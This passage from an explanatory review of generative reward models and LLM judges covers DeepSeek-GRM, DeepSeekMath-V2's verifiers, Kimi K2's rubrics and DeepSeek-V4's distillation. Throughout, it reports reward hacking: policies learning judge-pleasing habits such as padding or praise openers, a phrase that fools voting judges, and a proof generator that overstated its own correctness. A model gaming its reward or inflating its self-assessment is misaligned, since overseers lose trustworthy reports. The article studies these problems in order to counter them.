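R1-Zero's training method can thus produce a scorer for requests that R1-Zero's rules couldn't handle. The rule is exact, but its rewards are only as accurate as its answer key, which came from preference datasets and mathematics problems with known answers. DeepSeek had to relabel part of one dataset because of its poor quality.

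The judge also needed a strong KL penalty. Liu and colleagues tried several weights and found that 0.08, twice the weight in DeepSeekMath, was the most stable. When the weight was too small, the judge tended to fail on whole categories of comparison, such as ordinary chat or harmlessness, and became biased towards other categories.

GRPO raised the fine-tuned judge's average score across four benchmarks from 68.8 to 69.9. The gain was larger when the team left out the rejection-sampled judgments, from 66.1 to 68.7. A version that wrote critiques without principles reached only 67.5.

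### Voting, filtering and the benchmark results

A single-score reward model gives a response the same score every time, so running it again adds no information. DeepSeek-GRM can write different principles on each attempt and reach a different score, so the team samples several judgments and adds up the scores. With eight judgments, a response can earn up to 80 points instead of 10, which makes ties rarer and allows finer distinctions. The team shuffles the responses before each judgment to counter position bias.

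One coding example shows how unreliable a single judgment can be. Two programs compute a sequence of numbers. The second is correct, but the first has an extra term in its formula and returns 11 for an entry that should be 8. In one judgment, DeepSeek-GRM judged both programs wrong and gave each a score of 8. In another, it gave the first program a positive review and attributed that program's faulty formula to the second. Voting over more judgments produced the right result.

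The team trained a second model, called a meta reward model, to remove bad judgments before the vote. It estimates whether each judgment's verdict is right, and only the higher-scoring half of the judgments count. It is also a single-score reward model, but it scores judgments instead of answers.

The table compares DeepSeek-GRM with the team's single-score reward model, also built on Gemma-2-27B, and with GPT-4o. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge picked the better response.

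| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments with filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

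DeepSeek-GRM's higher average comes mainly from RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked to pick the less harmful of two responses, the single-score model was right 51.0 per cent of the time, close to chance, compared with 76.1 per cent for a single DeepSeek-GRM judgment. But the single-score model did better on PPE Preference, which uses choices collected from the public, and on PPE Correctness, which uses tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek-GRM still scored lower on both with 32 filtered judgments, though its accuracy was more even across subjects.

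DeepSeek-GRM's results on code are a good reason to keep running test cases. On MBPP-Plus, a set of short programming problems, it identified the correct one of two programs only 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 68.8 per cent for the single-score model. When the judge could see the correct answer, its accuracy on the whole of PPE Correctness, which includes MBPP-Plus, rose from 59.8 to 91.6 per cent. This supports giving a judge model a reference answer whenever one exists, as Qwen3's developers also did.

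Liu and colleagues also argue that extra judgments can help as much as using a larger model. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5 per cent with 32 judgments, and a judge built on DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 88.4 per cent with one. However, the larger judge was trained without GRPO, on only 50,000 sampled judgments, so the comparison probably understates how well it could score.

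The team acknowledges that DeepSeek-GRM is much slower than a single-score model of the same size, which hinders its use in large-scale reinforcement learning. Running the judgments in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. The judge also lags on checkable tasks and can't assess claims about current events, so the team suggests giving it tools such as a search engine or a way to run code. The team had tested the judge only on fixed responses, and left training a policy against it to future work.

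### Checking the critique as well as the verdict

The rule that trains DeepSeek-GRM rewards only the verdict, so a judge can earn full reward for a correct verdict even if its critique is nonsensical. Answer matchers have the same weakness because they can reward a lucky guess. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness for mathematical proofs.

R1's rules didn't cover proofs, and Shao and colleagues found that models trained on final answers still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious errors. The team collected 17,503 proof problems from an online archive of mathematics competitions and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians then graded a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

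From these grades, the team trained a verifier that lists a proof's problems and then scores it. If the mathematicians' score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier's reward is

$$R = R_{\mathrm{format}} \times \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)$$

where $R_{\mathrm{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its fifth step assumes the conclusion. A verifier that overlooks this, complains about an imaginary error in the second step and gives a 0 still earns the full reward. Anyone who tried to repair the proof with that critique would change the wrong step.

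To close this gap, mathematicians also graded the verifier's critiques, and the team trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. The meta-verifier's grade, between 0 and 1, now multiplies the verifier's reward, so a critique graded 0 earns nothing even if the score is right. The average grade of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. Because the meta-verifier supplied both the training signal and these grades, some of the rise may come from critiques that earn higher grades without being better.

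The team then used the verifier as the reward model for a proof generator, again with GRPO. When the generator had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find errors. Shao and colleagues therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

$$R = R_{\mathrm{format}} \times \big[\,0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m\,\big]$$

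Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and $m$ is the grade for the quality of the self-assessment. The table shows the reward for a correctly formatted response if $m$ is 1.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator that can't solve a problem gets a higher reward for reporting that it failed than for claiming success. It gets the highest reward for finding and fixing its errors before it finishes.

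As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find. The team had the verifier write many critiques of each new proof, and the meta-verifier checked every critique that reported a problem. If enough confirmed critiques agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof got a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely, and the team reports that its labels agreed well with experts' labels.

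For the competition tests, DeepSeekMath-V2 started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 critiques of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. Both results are gold-medal level. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

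Because people graded those proofs, the results are good evidence that a policy can train against a learned judge and improve at the real task. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because experts can settle whether a proof is valid in a way they can't settle which of two poems is better, and DeepSeek had expert grades for both proofs and critiques.

### Rubrics for open-ended requests

For general requests, *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt. A rubric for a letter of condolence might require that the letter mention the person who died, avoid advice and stay short. Giving the judge these criteria leaves less to its discretion than asking it only which letter is better. But a policy can learn to satisfy the rubric without writing a good letter. A cold letter could meet all three criteria, and the judge would have no criterion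 for marking it down.

DeepSeek combined rubrics with checkable answers to train agents that search the web. Some tasks were questions whose answers a verification agent had confirmed by searching. Others came from DeepSeek's existing data on helpfulness, limited to requests where searching made a measurable difference. For these, the generative reward model scored responses against detailed rubrics covering several aspects of quality.

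DeepSeek also made some apparently open-ended tasks checkable. A language model built 1,827 simulated environments with 4,417 tasks, and for each task it wrote a Python function to verify the solution. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs at least 800 yuan, lunch and dinner that day must together cost less than 350 yuan. A program can check these constraints against the simulated database, but judging whether the trip would be enjoyable would require a rubric.

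Moonshot has its policy model, Kimi K2, judge its own responses using rubrics, as *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) describes. Moonshot first trained K2 on a mixture of public and in-house preference data so that it could judge competently. K2 then answered a wide range of prompts, and another instance of K2 compared the responses in pairs. One rubric covers the main qualities Moonshot wanted, such as clarity and relevance, and people wrote others for particular needs.

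Another rubric forbids the model to open with praise or justify its own response, according to *Kimi K2 Post-Training*, a tutorial from the hosting company centron. These rules look like precautions against reward hacking. Without them, a policy might learn to call every question excellent or to end by explaining how thorough its answer was, because a judge model may score responses with such remarks higher.

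The tutorial also describes how Moonshot uses checkable tasks to keep refining the judge during training. If the judge prefers the wrong one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, an answer checker can expose the mistake and training can correct it. Moonshot's idea is that a judge that improves on such problems will also judge writing better.

Results from DeepSeek-GRM give this some support. When Liu and colleagues removed the preference data built from MATH problems, accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons fell from 78.3 to 70.4 per cent, while accuracy on its ordinary chat comparisons rose from 94.1 to 96.1 per cent. Mathematics data evidently helped with subtle comparisons outside mathematics. However, this experiment used a fixed training set, whereas Moonshot updates its judge while the policy is changing.

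### What scores open-ended work in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced single-score reward models with a generative reward model and prompts that come with rubrics. The policy serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its judgments and its answers. DeepSeek-V3 also judged its own responses, but DeepSeek trained V4 directly as a judge, alongside its other training.

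DeepSeek says it combined the roles because the judge can then use all of the policy's reasoning ability and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, from which it can generalise. It calls the resulting scores "highly robust" but gives no measurements with that claim.

DeepSeek still uses GRPO, but only to train the specialist models that it later combines by on-policy distillation. It also trains separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, using different length penalties. Distillation entirely replaces the single GRPO stage that ended V3.2's training.

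More than ten specialists guide the final model on the responses it writes. Training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the final model, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight given to that specialist. Suppose the final model is writing a proof and gives "therefore" a probability of 60 per cent and "suppose" 40 per cent, while the mathematics specialist gives them 20 and 80. Training moves the final model's probabilities towards the specialist's. It receives this guidance at every token, whereas GRPO usually has one reward for the whole response.

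One method takes less compute because it uses only the token that the final model generated. If that token is "therefore", and the specialist gives it a probability of 0.2 while the final model gives it 0.6, the log ratio is $\log(0.2/0.6) = -1.10$. A developer can use this number as the token's advantage in ordinary reinforcement learning code. DeepSeek found that this made the updates noisy and often unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities for all of the more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary at every position.

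During distillation, the final model gets no reward from the judge, so it can't learn to exploit the judge at that stage. But if a specialist has already learned a habit that the judge overrates, such as padding its answers, the final model will learn it too, because the loss measures only agreement with the specialists.

### Are written judgments harder to exploit?

One argument for written judgments is that people can read them. Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *R3* that people can't tell whether a score such as 0.6543 reflects helpfulness, correctness, coherence or some mixture of these. Their judge, R3, explains its scores and takes any rubric as part of its input, so a developer can change the criteria without retraining it. If the explanations keep praising a response's length, for example, the developer can add a criterion against padding.

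This only works if the explanation reflects what determined the score. Anugraha and colleagues built R3's training data by having DeepSeek-R1 assess 20,000 examples and write out its reasoning. They kept about 14,000 in which its score matched the known one. For a smaller set, they also removed examples that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model judged correctly five times out of five, leaving about 4,000. The first filter lets through correct scores with wrong explanations, the same weakness Shao and colleagues found in their proof verifier. However, Anugraha and colleagues also had people assess the quality of the explanations separately.

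Voting is another possible defence, but it works mainly against random errors. If a judge is wrong 30 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of seven judgments is wrong only 13 per cent of the time. But if the policy learns a phrase that fools the judge 70 per cent of the time, the majority is fooled 87 per cent of the time, so voting makes the trick more reliable.

Experiments give little reason to think that writing out an assessment is enough to protect a judge from bias or exploitation. MiniMax's generative reward model favoured long responses, and the bias kept returning during training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a policy learned to exploit a small checker that wrote out its reasoning, while checkers that gave only a verdict resisted misleading text better. Those checkers were much smaller than DeepSeek-V4 and only had to compare an answer with a reference,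 so a stronger judge might do better.

The evidence on the other side is also limited. Liu and colleagues cite the neuroscience example to show that a single-score reward model "could be hacked or biased", but the example shows only that the model scored an existing response wrongly. No policy had learned to produce that response by training against the reward model.

Using the policy as its own judge adds another risk, because both roles rely on the same knowledge and may miss the same errors. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator scored its own proofs much too highly until the team rewarded accurate self-assessment, which required a verifier trained on expert grades. For a poem or a piece of advice, the rubrics and the small set of human annotations have to correct the judge instead.

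A direct test would train both a single-score reward model and a generative judge on the same set of human preferences. Researchers would then train identical policies against each and, at regular intervals, ask people to compare the policies' responses without seeing the scores. Benchmarks such as RewardBench can't measure whether a policy would learn to exploit a judge, because their responses are fixed.
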